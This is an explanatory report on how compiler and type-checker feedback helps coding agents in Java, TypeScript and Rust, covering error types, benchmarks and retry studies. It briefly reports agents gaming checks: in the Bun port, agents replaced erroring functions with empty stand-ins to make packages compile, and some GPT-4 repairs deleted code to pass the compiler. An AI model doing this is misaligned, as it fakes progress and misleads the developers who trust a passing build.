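# Compiler and type-checker feedback for coding agents working in Java, TypeScript and Rust

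## What does a compiler tell a coding agent, and how does the agent use it?

A coding agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it read files, change them and run commands. Developers use agents to fix bugs, add features or move a program from one language to another. In Java, TypeScript and Rust, a compiler or type checker examines the agent's code before any test can run. These languages are statically typed, which means the checker works out the type of every value (such as a whole number, a piece of text or a list of customers) from the source code alone and rejects code that uses a value in a way its type does not allow. In Python and JavaScript, most such mistakes appear only when the program runs.

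When a compiler or type checker rejects code, it returns one or more diagnostics. Each diagnostic is a message that usually includes an error code, a location and an explanation. The harness, the software around the model, runs the compiler and adds these messages to the text the model reads next.

### The agent loop and the order of the checks

In the agent loop, the model edits code, the harness runs a tool, and the model reads the result and edits again. The full record of one agent's actions and observations on one task is its trajectory. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (Xiang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that used this kind of loop did better on Rust than agents that followed a fixed sequence of steps.

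*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) treats the compiler as a function C that takes the text of a program and returns a pair (ok, err). The value ok is true or false, and err is the text of the diagnostics, which is empty when ok is true. If ok is false, the model receives its original instructions again, together with the program and err, and either rewrites or edits the program. The loop ends when ok is true. The program is the only input to C, so the result does not depend on what the developer wanted the program to do. Much of the disagreement about compiler feedback starts from this limitation.

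This kind of feedback is post-generation because it arrives after the model has finished a file or an edit, though some newer tools check incomplete code.

The checks inside C run in order, which the Rust Project's *Overview of the compiler* describes for rustc, the Rust compiler. First, rustc parses the text into a tree and finds faults such as a missing brace. Name resolution then works out which declaration each name refers to, so a misspelt function or a forgotten import fails here. Type checking comes next. The borrow checker, which enforces Rust's rules on which code may read or change a value at a given time, runs after that, on a simplified form of the program that maps the paths execution can take. rustc must finish these checks before it produces a program that tests can run. Java and TypeScript have the first three stages but no borrow checker.

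An early failure can hide later ones. Rustc does not borrow-check a function whose types are wrong, so an agent may fix a type error correctly and then get a borrow error. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the same problem on a much larger scale. Jarred Sumner, who created the JavaScript runtime Bun, used Claude agents to move about 535,000 lines of code from Zig to Rust. After the agents untangled circular dependencies between the roughly 100 packages of the new code, about 16,000 compile errors appeared. A rising error count is therefore a poor measure of an agent's progress.

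TypeScript code can often run even when it fails type checking, as Ronacher (2026) points out in *A Language For Agents*. This can mislead an agent, which sees a working program alongside a failing check. In Java and Rust, a type error normally prevents the compiler from producing a program to run.

### What a diagnostic contains

Suppose that a function receives some text called `name` and tries to store it in a variable `n` that should hold a number. Java's compiler, javac, prints this:

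```
Main.java:3: error: incompatible types: String cannot be converted to int
        int n = name;
                ^
1 error
```

The message gives the file and line, the type that javac found (`String`), the type that the variable needs (`int`) and a caret under the faulty expression. It has no error code and no suggested fix. The TypeScript compiler, tsc, is terser still when its output goes to another program and not to a terminal:

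```
main.ts(2,9): error TS2322: Type 'string' is not assignable to type 'number'.
```

Here there is a code, TS2322, and an exact line and column. The source line is missing, so an agent that does not have the file in view must open it. When the types are large objects, tsc adds indented lines that trace the mismatch down to one property, and for some libraries those lines become very long. Rustc prints the most of the three:

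```
error[E0308]: mismatched types
 --> src/main.rs:2:18
  |
2 |     let n: i32 = name;
  |            ---   ^^^^ expected `i32`, found `String`
  |            |
  |            expected due to this
```

The carets mark the faulty expression, and the dashes mark the declaration that created the expectation. The Rust Project's *Errors and lints*, a guide for compiler developers, lists the parts of a diagnostic: a severity level, a code, a main message, a location, labels such as these, and optional notes. Looking up the code gives a longer description of the problem.

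The Rust Project puts suggested fixes in separate "help" lines, which can carry a confidence level so that automatic tools can decide whether to apply the change. *How Rust's Compiler Catches What Coding Agents Get Wrong*, by the software developer Marc Love, gives an example in which a program passes a list to a function that takes ownership of it, then tries to use the list again. The help line suggests passing a copy instead, if the effect on performance is acceptable, and shows the edited line. An agent can apply that edit in one step, but the message doesn't resolve the design question of whether the program should copy the list at all.

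### A borrow error, step by step

Borrow errors have no counterpart in Java or TypeScript, and practitioners argue about them more than about any other errors. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues give a small example, which a language model wrote when asked for a function that strips a fixed-size header from a message and formats the rest for a log. The comments are added here.

```rust
fn fmt_msg(msg: &mut String) -> String {
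    let tag = &msg[..HEADER_SIZE];       // borrow the header
    msg.drain(..HEADER_SIZE);            // remove it: rejected
    let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");  // read the borrow again
    let body = msg;
    let n = body.lines().count();        // count the lines left
    format!("{} {}: {}", prio, n, body)
}
```

In Rust, every value has one owner, the variable responsible for it. Other code can borrow the value through an immutable reference, which permits only reading, or a mutable reference, which also permits changes. A value can have many immutable references or a single mutable one, but not both over the same stretch of code.

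The first line of the body makes `tag` an immutable reference to the opening characters of `msg`, without copying them. The call to `drain` needs mutable access to `msg` to delete those characters. The next line reads `tag`, so the immutable borrow is still live when `drain` runs, and the compiler rejects the function. This rule prevents a bug that a C compiler would allow in equivalent code. After the deletion, the rest of the message moves up to fill the gap, so `tag` would point at the body of the message and the function would look for the word "HIGH" in the wrong text.

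The compiler reports this kind of conflict as error E0502 and usually labels three places: the first borrow, the access that conflicts with it, and the later use that keeps the first borrow alive. These places can be many lines apart. In an error message posted to the Rust users' forum under the title *Why am I getting this error (E0502)?*, the labels pointed to lines 1909 and 1928 of one file.

The repair in *Generative Compilation* changes one line:

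```rust
let tag = msg[..HEADER_SIZE].to_string();
```

Now `tag` owns a copy of the header. The borrow needed to make the copy ends before `drain` begins, so the function compiles. The Rust Project's official entry for the error, *Error code E0502*, instead recommends finishing with other references before changing the value. In `fmt_msg`, that would mean moving the test for "HIGH" above the call to `drain`, which would avoid the copy.

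An agent could also repair the function badly by deleting the call to `drain`. That would remove the conflict and let the function compile, but every log entry would include the header that the function was supposed to remove. The compiler returns the same result, ok = true, for all three versions.

### What a successful compile leaves to the tests

A successful compile establishes that every name refers to something and every function call has arguments of the right types. In Rust, code that stays within the language's safe subset cannot use memory after freeing it, free it twice, or let two threads change the same data without coordination. The Rust Project lists borrow-checker errors among the diagnostics whose level is fixed, so users cannot switch these checks off as they can a style warning. TypeScript guarantees less, because the compiler removes its types before the program runs.

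None of this feedback shows whether the code behaves correctly. The repaired `fmt_msg` still crashes on a message shorter than `HEADER_SIZE`, because the type `String` doesn't specify a length. Sumner describes a subtler case from the Bun port. The original Zig code checked a condition with `assert`, an ordinary function whose argument always runs. The Rust version used the similar-looking `debug_assert!`, but Rust removes that whole expression from release builds. The argument was a call that registered a file for live reloading, so the code compiled and worked in testing builds but broke live reloading for some users of the release build. Sumner counts 19 known regressions from the port, all since fixed, even though Bun's full test suite had passed on every platform before the merge.

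Researchers therefore judge agents by tests rather than by compilation, usually on repository tasks. The agent receives a complete codebase and the text of a real issue filed by a user, and it must produce a patch (a set of edits) that resolves the issue. Researchers then check the patch with tests hidden from the agent. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which the final patch passes all the required tests.

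Xiang and colleagues built 500 such tasks, Rust-SWE-bench, from 34 open-source projects. They took past changes that had fixed an issue and altered the project's tests, then ran the new tests before and after the human fix. They kept a task only if the fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing test. The tasks are large, with a median human fix of about 40 lines in four files and an average of 140 lines in ten files. The best existing agent in the study resolved 21.2% of them and the researchers' own agent resolved 28.6%. Both used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025 that current models far outperform.

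Xiang and colleagues count a failure to compile as a failure of the tests, so in a compiled language a single type error anywhere in the package can make the agent fail the whole task, however good the rest of its patch is. The agent can also fail because of an error it never saw. If the hidden tests call a new function by a name that the agent did not choose, the patch compiles by itself, but the tests fail to compile against it.

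### The dispute among practitioners

Love argues that Rust suits agents because its compiler reports errors before the code runs and points to the lines involved. In a dynamically typed language, a mistake may instead cause a crash some distance from its source, and the agent uses up context (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) working backwards to find it. In Love's experience, the errors that remain after compilation are mostly in business logic, which people ought to review anyway. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) similarly argues that types are a safeguard for code that nobody on the team wrote by hand. It cites a finding that 94% of the compile errors in model-written code are type-check failures, a figure that leaves out errors the compiler doesn't catch.

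Sumner's port of Bun is the most ambitious example of this kind. A checking command wrote the 16,000 errors to files, and 64 instances of Claude worked through them package by package in groups of four. In each group, one instance fixed the errors, two reviewed its changes and the fourth applied the corrections. The rewrite took 11 days from start to merge. Anthropic makes Claude and owns Bun, so the account is not disinterested, though it is unusually frank about what went wrong.

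In a Hacker News discussion of *RustAssistant*, a paper on repairing Rust compile errors with language models, the user lolinder described a model that drifted further from the intended behaviour with each attempt to satisfy the borrow checker. Its last attempt was usually much worse than its first. Another user had seen models cycle between two or three fixes that did not compile. The participants were using models such as Claude 3.7, but the problem also appeared in a later model. In May 2026, Sumner's agents, running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, were told to get every package compiling, and at first they did so by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He added a rule for the reviewing agents, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

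*In Support Of Shitty Types* (Ronacher, 2025) reports that the author's agents did worse when he added TypeScript's type check to their loop. They would get the code running, discover the type errors late, and then use a lot of context going round in circles. Checking after every edit used even more. Very elaborate library types made things worse because the models could not make sense of them, and Ronacher found that agents coped better with Go's simpler types. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* reports a related problem from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents. When hundreds of agents shared one project and every change had to be fully correct, a typo or a changed function could stall them all, as agents left their own tasks to work on the same fault.

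Participants in the Hacker News thread disagreed partly about what an agent should check its code against. One said that "it compiles" is a poor stand-in for "it does what I want", and preferred to write a single end-to-end test and let the agent work towards that. Another, noodletheworld, replied in effect that good tests are hard to generate, whereas any agent can confirm that code compiles before handing it over. Participants also disagreed about borrow errors. Some expected a fix in one place to force changes elsewhere, while others thought such changes were too mechanical to give an agent much trouble.

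These accounts are hard to compare because they come from different models, languages and projects. Of these writers, only Ronacher reports trying the same kind of work with and without the check, and he gives no figures. By February 2026 he was choosing TypeScript over Python for some work because agents did much better with it. This may be due to training data rather than the type checker. In GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era*, Anders Hejlsberg, TypeScript's lead architect, says that a model's ability to write a language is roughly proportional to how much of that language was in its training data, which includes a great deal of TypeScript.

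## Which compile errors do agents make, and how often?

Agents that fix issues in Rust projects seem to make simpler mistakes far more often than borrow errors, though practitioners argue most about the borrow checker. In the most detailed count so far, agents mostly referred to modules, types and functions that the compiler could not find, or called methods that a type did not have. Borrow errors are more prominent when a model translates C into Rust or writes a whole program from scratch. For TypeScript, researchers have measured how often agents leave code broken, but not which errors break it. No published breakdown of errors seems to exist for Java agents.

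### Errors while fixing issues in Rust

The count comes from Rust-SWE-bench, the 500 issue-fixing tasks described earlier. Xiang and colleagues began with about 80,000 merged changes from 87 popular projects. Automatic filters and test runs left 1,040 candidates. The researchers reviewed these by hand and dropped tasks with vague descriptions, unreliable tests or a solution given away in the issue text. Of the final tasks, 52% are bug fixes and 27% are new features.

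They ran each of four agents with four models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o, o4-mini and Qwen3. OpenHands and SWE-agent work in an agent loop, while Agentless and AutoCodeRover follow planned stages. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, resolving 21.2% of the tasks, the figure given earlier. With the same model, SWE-agent resolved 15.0%, AutoCodeRover 9.2% and Agentless 7.2%. No agent resolved more than 8.2% with any other model.

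OpenHands ran into an average of three compile errors per task. One wrong import can produce several diagnostics, so this is not necessarily three separate mistakes. Xiang and colleagues list thirteen common error codes with their share of all compile errors, and they sort nine of the codes into two groups:

| Code | What went wrong | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0599 | The type has no such method | 18.1% | Types and traits |
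| E0433 | Unknown package, module or type | 16.2% | Repository structure |
| E0432 | Import that the compiler cannot resolve | 12.1% | Repository structure |
| E0425 | Unknown variable or function | 8.5% | Repository structure |
| E0308 | Type mismatch | 6.8% | Types and traits |
| E0277 | The type lacks a required trait | 6.5% | Types and traits |
| E0412 | Unknown type name | 5.7% | Repository structure |
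| E0753 | Documentation comment in the wrong place | 3.1% | None |
| E0282 | The compiler cannot infer a type | 1.8% | None |
| E0609 | The struct has no such field | 1.5% | None |
| E0061 | Wrong number of arguments | 1.2% | None |
| E0405 | Unknown trait name | 1.2% | Repository structure |
| E0407 | The trait has no such method | 1.2% | Types and traits |

The repository-structure group makes up 43.7% of all errors. In these errors, the agent uses a name that the compiler cannot resolve at that point in the code, usually because the agent has misjudged where the project keeps things or what a file has to import. For example, an issue in the Bevy game engine described a crash that occurred because a certain kind of object lost the record of its own type when cloned, and a later call needed that record. OpenHands, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, tried to write a small test to reproduce the crash,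 but the test failed to compile for a reason unrelated to the bug: the agent had not brought Bevy's modules and dependencies into scope.

Type and trait errors make up 32.6%. A trait is a named set of methods that a type can implement, much like an interface in Java or TypeScript. Rust code often allows an operation only on types that have certain traits, and an agent can write a syntactically valid line that breaks such a requirement. For example, while working on an issue in the template engine Askama, SWE-agent running o4-mini tried to call a method on an object whose type did not meet the method's trait conditions, and the call kept producing error E0599.

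The percentages make the groups look more distinct than they are. Rust also reports E0599, the most common error in the table, when the method exists but belongs to a trait that the file has not imported. Some of these errors may therefore be import mistakes, which an agent can fix with one line, while the Askama case may need a design change. Three of the ungrouped codes (E0282, E0609 and E0061) also concern types, and adding them would bring the second group to about 37%, still below the first.

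About a third of the errors that OpenHands hit with Claude Sonnet 3.7 came up while it was trying to reproduce the issue, which is itself difficult for Rust agents. Many of the errors counted therefore probably come from temporary test code rather than the patch the agent submits.

### What the count shows about borrow errors

The thirteen codes cover about 84% of the errors, and none of them comes from the borrow checker. If the table lists the thirteen most frequent codes, as its ordering suggests, each borrow-checker code accounts for less than 1.2% of the errors, and these agents misplaced a documentation comment more often than they caused any single kind of borrow conflict.

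Borrow errors as a whole were not necessarily rare. Rust has many separate codes for them, and ten codes just below the cut-off would add up to nearly 12% of all errors. The compiler also checks imports before borrowing, which lowers the count because an agent that never fixes its failed imports never sees its borrow errors.

Error counts also don't measure difficulty. An agent might fix ten missing imports in two steps and then use the rest of its budget on one borrow conflict, and imports would still have the highest count in the table. The practitioners who complained about the borrow checker were mostly describing errors that took many attempts to fix, and such errors could still be uncommon.

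The count also comes from early-2025 models, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current agents on the same kind of task. *RepoLaunch* (2026) sorts newer agents' failed attempts by pattern, such as a loop of edits and errors, but gives no error codes. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. They re-ran every intermediate program the agents wrote and found that agents still repeatedly produce code that does not compile in languages they are less proficient in. They do not say which errors were responsible.

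### Type mismatches in newer models

The best recent evidence on error codes comes from the generative compilation study. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven 2026 models, ranging from the small Qwen 3.5 9B to Claude Opus 4.8, on two kinds of Rust task. In the first, the model translated C files into Rust and had to fit its code into a skeleton that already defined the data structures and function signatures. In the second, it wrote a small command-line program using a library whose interface had recently changed, so code based on the older version might no longer compile.

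Type mismatch (E0308) was the most common error in both the translation tasks (38.2% of reports) and the library tasks (37.4%). In Rust-SWE-bench its share was 6.8%. When models translated C, the second most common error was using a field that the Rust struct did not have (9.5%), since the skeleton did not always arrange the data as the C code had. With the changed libraries, it was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments (18.1%, compared with 1.2% in Rust-SWE-bench). Most errors concerned types, but borrow errors also appeared, including E0502, the conflict in the `fmt_msg` example, and E0507, which rustc reports when code tries to take ownership of a borrowed value.

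The skeletons gave the models many of the names they needed, and each library task fitted in one file, so there was little project structure to get wrong. The comparison therefore doesn't show that newer models have become better at finding their way around a project and now fail on subtler things.

The method of counting matters even more. The shares cover only errors that the researchers' tool caught while the model was still writing a file. At that stage, the model may still define an unknown function further down, so the tool delays reporting such errors. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues measured these delays by replaying 961 faulty files. Among the quarter of errors that the tool reported latest, 63.8% were unresolved names or imports and 26.7% were missing methods or functions. These are the most common errors in Rust-SWE-bench, and a count of mid-file errors will tend to miss them.

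The study shows that compile errors still occur. Without any compiler feedback, about 52% of Claude Opus 4.8's outputs failed to compile on each kind of task. But the translation tasks were chosen to be hard. The researchers started with 100 and kept the 20 or so that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex had not solved at the first attempt.

### Does translation from C cause more borrow errors?

Translating C to Rust probably leads to borrow-checker errors because C allows any number of pointers to the same data and leaves the programmer to decide when to free it. A model that follows the C code closely reproduces this pattern in Rust, where the borrow checker rejects it.

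*AdaTrans* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a C program that reads words one at a time, copies each into its own piece of memory and keeps a list of pointers to the copies. The model's Rust version reads each word into a string that exists for only one pass of the loop, but stores a reference to it in a list that outlives the loop. The compiler reports E0597 because the list would point to strings that no longer exist. To fix the error, the list has to own the strings, so its type must change from `Vec<&str>` to `Vec<String>`. Changing how the program reads its input does not help.

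Liu and colleagues translated 104 contest solutions with GPT-4o mini and classified each unsolved problem at the first round of repair. Ownership and borrow errors affected 38.5% of these problems, or two-thirds of those whose programs did not compile. Syntax or type errors affected 19.2%, and the remaining 42.3% compiled but failed their tests.

Other studies of translation broadly agree but give less detail. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) attributes most compile errors to Rust's safety rules, especially ownership and borrowing. *CRUST-Bench* (2025), the benchmark from which Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues took their translation tasks, found that type mismatches and borrow errors were both common.

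Copying C code cannot fully explain borrow errors, because models also make them when they have no C code to copy. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied programs that seven models wrote for 1,651 contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. They used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the errors by cause, after checking its labels against those of human experts. In Rust, 43.4% of the compile errors were incompatible types, 20.5% were missing imports and 16.7% broke the rules on ownership and lifetimes (how long a reference stays valid). That last share is well below the translation figure, but it is large enough to suggest that writing a whole program is part of the cause. Anyone writing a program from scratch has to decide which part owns each piece of data, whereas an agent fixing an issue mostly works within a design where the maintainers have already decided this.

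The size of the difference between translation and issue fixing is unknown because nobody has run the same models on both and counted errors the same way. Liu and colleagues count problems, while Xiang and colleagues count errors, and GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024. Even so, experience from a large port to Rust is a poor guide to how often the borrow checker will reject an agent's bug fixes in an existing Rust project.

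### TypeScript agents and the errors they leave behind

*Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models (two from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family and Google's Gemma 4 31B) on real issues from C, C++ and TypeScript projects. Depending on the model, 24–37% of the attempts that produced a patch introduced at least one compile error along the way. Of the attempts that introduced an error, 30–74% still had compile errors in the final patch. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends of these ranges suggests that roughly 7–27% of all patches had compile errors.

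In 17–38% of the attempts that ended with compile errors, the agent never compiled at least one file after breaking it. Better diagnostics would not have helped in those attempts, because the agent would not have seen them. In the other 62–83%, the agent compiled every broken file at some point after the mistake, so the compiler could have reported the problem, but the attempt still ended with errors.

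These ranges mix the languages, but Du and colleagues also give separate results for the final patches. With the ordinary harness, 86.5%, 90.7% and 96.9% of the edited TypeScript files compiled for the three models. The figures for C and C++ were slightly lower. A file can compile by itself and still break code elsewhere, so the researchers also ran each TypeScript project's own type check, which failed after about 8–20% of attempts. All three models are mid-sized, and Du and colleagues accept that frontier models may make fewer errors.

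They do not break the errors down by code. One case in *Opera* (2026) shows how an agent can see a TypeScript error and leave it unfixed. The agent was working on Proton Mail's web code and had to make a function accept any string. The type checker returned TS2322, the mismatch shown earlier, for a return statement, and TS2345, which tsc reports when an argument has the wrong type. In the second error, the code passed an ordinary string where one of a fixed set of mailbox labels was required.

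The agent corrected the return statement in its next turn, but then got sidetracked searching the project's constants. When it ran the check again, TS2345 was still there. A second model monitoring the trajectory pointed out the remaining error, and the agent then made a one-line change to declare the labels as a list of plain strings. Both errors were type mismatches, though a single trajectory can't show how common they are.

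### The gap for Java

The closest substitute for a Java count is the contest study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which models wrote single files without an agent's tools. Incompatible types made up 43.0% of the Java compile errors, almost the same share as in Rust, followed by a missing public class (16.4%), undeclared variables (15.7%) and missing imports (8.1%). In one case of incompatible types, the model used the remainder operator `%` with an ordinary number and a `BigInteger`, Java's class for very large whole numbers, which does not support that operator.

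Compile errors were also much less frequent in Java than in Rust. Across the whole study, 6,996 Java programs failed to compile, compared with 23,416 Rust programs for the same set of problems. The trajectories Wu and colleagues collected from newer models fit with this. In Java, the median number of turns to the first correct program was one for all three open-weight models. In Rust, it was one for two of the models and three for the other. A program that passes its tests has compiled, so at least half of the successful Java runs reached a working solution without a compile error.

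Contest programs are a weak guide to work in a large Java codebase, where the error shares would probably differ. An agent that edits an existing project would rarely forget a public class, because the files already have one. Missing imports would probably account for more than 8.1% of errors. A contest solution needs little beyond Java's standard library, part of which is available without an import. In a real project, the agent also has to import the project's own classes, which it must first find among hundreds of files.

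## Does feeding compile errors back lead to working code?

In most experiments so far, models that receive compile errors and try again produce more working programs than models that get one attempt. On hard Rust tasks, the share of correct programs more than doubles. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra attempts rather than the error messages, but few studies have tried to separate the two.

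### Rust tasks with and without feedback

The generative compilation study has the clearest comparison. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on translating C files into Rust and on writing programs that use recently changed libraries. Each model did every task twice, once without feedback and once with compiler feedback after each complete attempt, for up to 15 rounds on the library tasks and up to 20 on the translations. The model could not search the project or decide when to compile, so the sequence of steps was fixed. It received no test results, only the compiler's feedback.

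Averaged over all models and tasks, feedback cut the share of outputs that failed to compile from 65.9% to 20.7%. The share that passed the unit tests rose from about 26% to 59.5%. The results for a strong model and a weak one show the range:

| Model and task | Fails to compile, no feedback | Fails to compile, with feedback | Correct, no feedback | Correct, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, translation | 51.8% | 7.5% | 32.0% | 61.0% |
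| Claude Opus 4.8, changed libraries | 51.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, translation | 85.5% | 36.0% | 8.3% | 30.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, changed libraries | 90.0% | 43.3% | 10.0% | 48.3% |

On the library tasks, the small Qwen model with feedback did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8 without it.

Programs that compiled after feedback passed their tests almost as often as programs that compiled without it (about 75% and 77%, found by dividing the averages). This suggests that models did not commonly fix compile errors at the expense of what the program was supposed to do, as some practitioners worry they will. The pass rate depends much more on the task. With feedback, about 90% of the compiling library programs were correct, compared with 61% of the compiling translations.

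After 15 rounds of feedback, 79.2% of outputs compiled, and five more rounds raised that only to 80.5%, so more attempts would not have fixed many of the remaining errors. The failures were unevenly spread. Kimi K2.7 Code's translations still failed to compile 38.6% of the time, and GLM 5.2 failed on 45.0% of the library tasks, although both models are far larger than the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

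### When the model barely knows the language

Feedback made an even larger difference in Idris, a functional language with very few users. GitHub has about 2,300 Idris repositories and more than 24 million Python ones, so a model has probably seen little Idris in training. Idris also has dependent types, which means that a type can include a value, such as the length of a list. The compiler then checks that the code is consistent with that length.

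Li and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, gave GPT-5 all 56 Idris exercises from the practice site Exercism. It solved 22 at the first attempt. On the exercises that also exist in Python, it solved 45 of 50. The researchers then tried several kinds of help, separately, on the exercises it had failed:

| Help given to GPT-5 | Exercises solved, of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
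| Error messages from the Exercism site, one round | 27 |
| Error messages from the Exercism site, five rounds | 27 |
| A manual of common Idris mistakes, written by GPT-5 | 30 |
| The official Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Local compile errors and failed tests, up to 20 rounds | 54 |

In one exercise, GPT-5 had to write an Idris program that answers a remark differently depending on whether it is a question, a shout or silence. Its first program looked reasonable but used syntax and library functions that Idris does not have. Over five rounds, GPT-5 restructured the conditions, removed the unsupported imports and wrote the missing helper functions, and the program then passed its tests. The other exercises went similarly. On the hard ones, GPT-5 spent most of its rounds fixing compile errors and needed few more once the program compiled.

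On two exercises, GPT-5 reached the limit of 20 rounds without producing a working program. Each automatic fix caused new compile errors in the helper functions, the types or the code that ran the tests.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect in ABAP, the language of SAP's business software. Llama 3.3 70B produced no valid program on the first attempt, but five rounds of compiler feedback raised its success rate to 20.8%.

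### Programs that compile and are still wrong

RustAssistant, the tool behind the Hacker News discussion described earlier, was an early demonstration of this kind of repair. In *Fixing Rust Compilation Errors using LLMs*, Deligiannis, Lal and colleagues (2023) searched the history of the 100 most popular Rust packages and found 182 commits (saved versions of the code) that did not compile. RustAssistant sent GPT-4 each error with the surrounding code, applied the patch GPT-4 returned and compiled again. It got 134 of the 182 commits (73.6%) to compile. The researchers read all 134 repairs and judged that nine changed the program's behavior. In a few of these, GPT-4 had removed code or rewritten unrelated functions.

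They also wrote 270 small programs, each with a different compile error and a unit test. GPT-4 repaired 250. Of the 20 failures, 14 compiled but failed the test, and five still had compile errors. One program shifted 7.0 left by two bits, which Rust allows only for integer types. Shifting an integer left by two bits multiplies it by four, but GPT-4 replaced the shift with multiplication by 2, so the program compiled and returned half the intended value.

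A later experiment in C found a much bigger gap between how often code compiled and how often it worked. In *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026) gave 699 tasks from the Rosetta Code collection to 16 models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Each model had either one attempt or up to five attempts with error messages from the gcc compiler. Feedback raised every model's compile rate, by 5.3 to 79.4 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B went from 92.0% to 99.9%.

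The tasks have no test suites, so the researchers checked three of them by hand for all 16 models. Their verdicts add up to 12 correct programs out of 48 without the compiler and 16 with it. Partly correct programs rose from 10 to 18. Most of the programs that feedback got running therefore did only part of the task. With only three tasks, this is weak evidence about the size of the gap. In *HELIOS* (2026), a study of turning machine code back into source code, correctness rose almost as much as compilation did. Compiler feedback raised GPT-4.1 Mini's compile rate from 89.6% to 96.5% and its rate of correct programs from 50.3% to 55.9%.

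Kjellberg and colleagues also found that feedback reduced some kinds of mistakes more than others. On the tasks where feedback helped most, errors involving undefined functions fell by 87% and syntax errors by 75%. Programs in the wrong language, usually Python, fell by only 44%, and answers that mixed code with unmarked prose fell by 36%. When gcc receives Python, it reports C syntax errors but not that the file is in the wrong language.

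Qwen 3 4B made the largest gain in the study, from 18.0% to 97.4%, but this gain is also the hardest to attribute to the compiler. The model's second attempts shared almost no text with its first and differed by an average of 338 lines. Unlike the first prompt, the repair prompt asked for the program in a marked code block, which the researchers' software searched for when extracting the code. This clearer instruction may explain much of the gain.

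For larger programs, the best account of the remaining failures comes from a study of Android Lint, a tool that scans app projects for mistakes. Developers can add their own checks, which are small programs in Java or Kotlin. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) gave four models plain descriptions of 113 real checks, such as one that warns developers who seed a secure random number generator with a fixed value. The model wrote each check, then had up to four chances to repair it using compile errors and messages from failed tests, without seeing the tests themselves.

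With repair, the pass rate ranged from 49.6% for Kimi K2.7 Code to 80.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Many of the early compile errors came from calls to Lint functions that do not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini used the compiler's messages to correct most of these calls, and about 95% of their checks compiled. For Kimi and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, only 77.0% and 74.3% compiled. When those two models also received excerpts from the Lint reference documentation, their compile rates rose above 90%.

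Supplying the documentation did not raise the pass rate among checks that compiled. Of the compiling checks that failed their tests, 87% missed a problem they should have reported. An error about a missing function identifies what to change, but a failed test shows only that the check missed something, so the model has to use the original description to work out what.

### From a compiling file to a resolved task

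In a real repository, an agent has to get through several stages between compiling a file and fixing an issue. Du and colleagues measured four of them for agents using OpenCode, an ordinary harness in which the agent can run the compiler whenever it chooses. Their best model was Gemma 4 31B, with these results:

| Measure | TypeScript | C and C++ |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files that compile by themselves | 96.9% | 95.7% |
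| Projects that build with the patch | 92.3% | 64.4% |
| Tests that pass | 89.1% | 58.8% |
| Tasks resolved | 36.2% | 26.8% |

A build also catches errors in files the agent never touched. If the agent renames a function, the file that defines it still compiles, but every other file that uses the old name has an error. For TypeScript, "builds" means the whole project passes its own type check. For C and C++, the build also includes the hidden tests, which may call functions that the patch does not define. This probably explains much of the larger drop in the C and C++ column.

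The tests also check behaviour. A project that doesn't build scores zero on this measure, so TypeScript's score could not exceed 92.3%. Among projects that did build, roughly 97% of the tests passed.

The large drop comes at the last step, where every test has to pass. A patch that passes 49 tests out of 50 scores 98% on the third measure and zero on the fourth. Most tests in an established project probably cover features unrelated to the issue, so a patch can pass nearly all of them without fixing it.

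These figures give a rough limit on what better compiler feedback could do for this model. About 39% of the TypeScript patches that built resolved their tasks, so if every patch had built and the additional ones had succeeded at the same rate, the resolve rate would have risen from 36.2% to about 39%. This is consistent with the results of the researchers' own system for catching errors earlier, which raised compile rates but did not significantly raise resolve rates. The Rust tasks left much more room for improvement because two-thirds of the first attempts did not compile.

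### Did the messages cause the gains?

In the Rust and C experiments, models without feedback had one attempt, while models with feedback had as many as 5 to 21. Any model that varies its answers will do better with more attempts. A proper test needs a comparison in which the model gets just as many attempts but less information about what went wrong.

A harness could ignore the compiler's error messages and request new programs until one compiles. If each attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 at a library task had an independent 51.7% chance of failing to compile, four attempts in a row would fail about 7% of the time (0.517⁴), close to the 6.7% that still failed after real feedback. If the compiling programs were correct as often as before, about 83% of the tasks would end with a correct program, compared with 85.0% with real feedback.

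That calculation overstates the benefit of blind retries because it treats failures as independent. A model that misremembers a library will tend to make the same mistake again, and if it failed on exactly the same tasks every time, blind retries would achieve nothing. The actual benefit lies between these two cases, but the study has no condition that would show where.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) ran a controlled test of retry feedback on short Python problems, using three small Qwen models. After a failure, the model either started afresh from the original prompt, saw its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, or saw the program with the actual test output. Each condition allowed eight retries. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of the problems by starting afresh and 68.8% in each of the other two conditions. Test output seemed to add 12.2 points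 when measured against a single attempt, but its score was 6.1 points lower than that of starting afresh.

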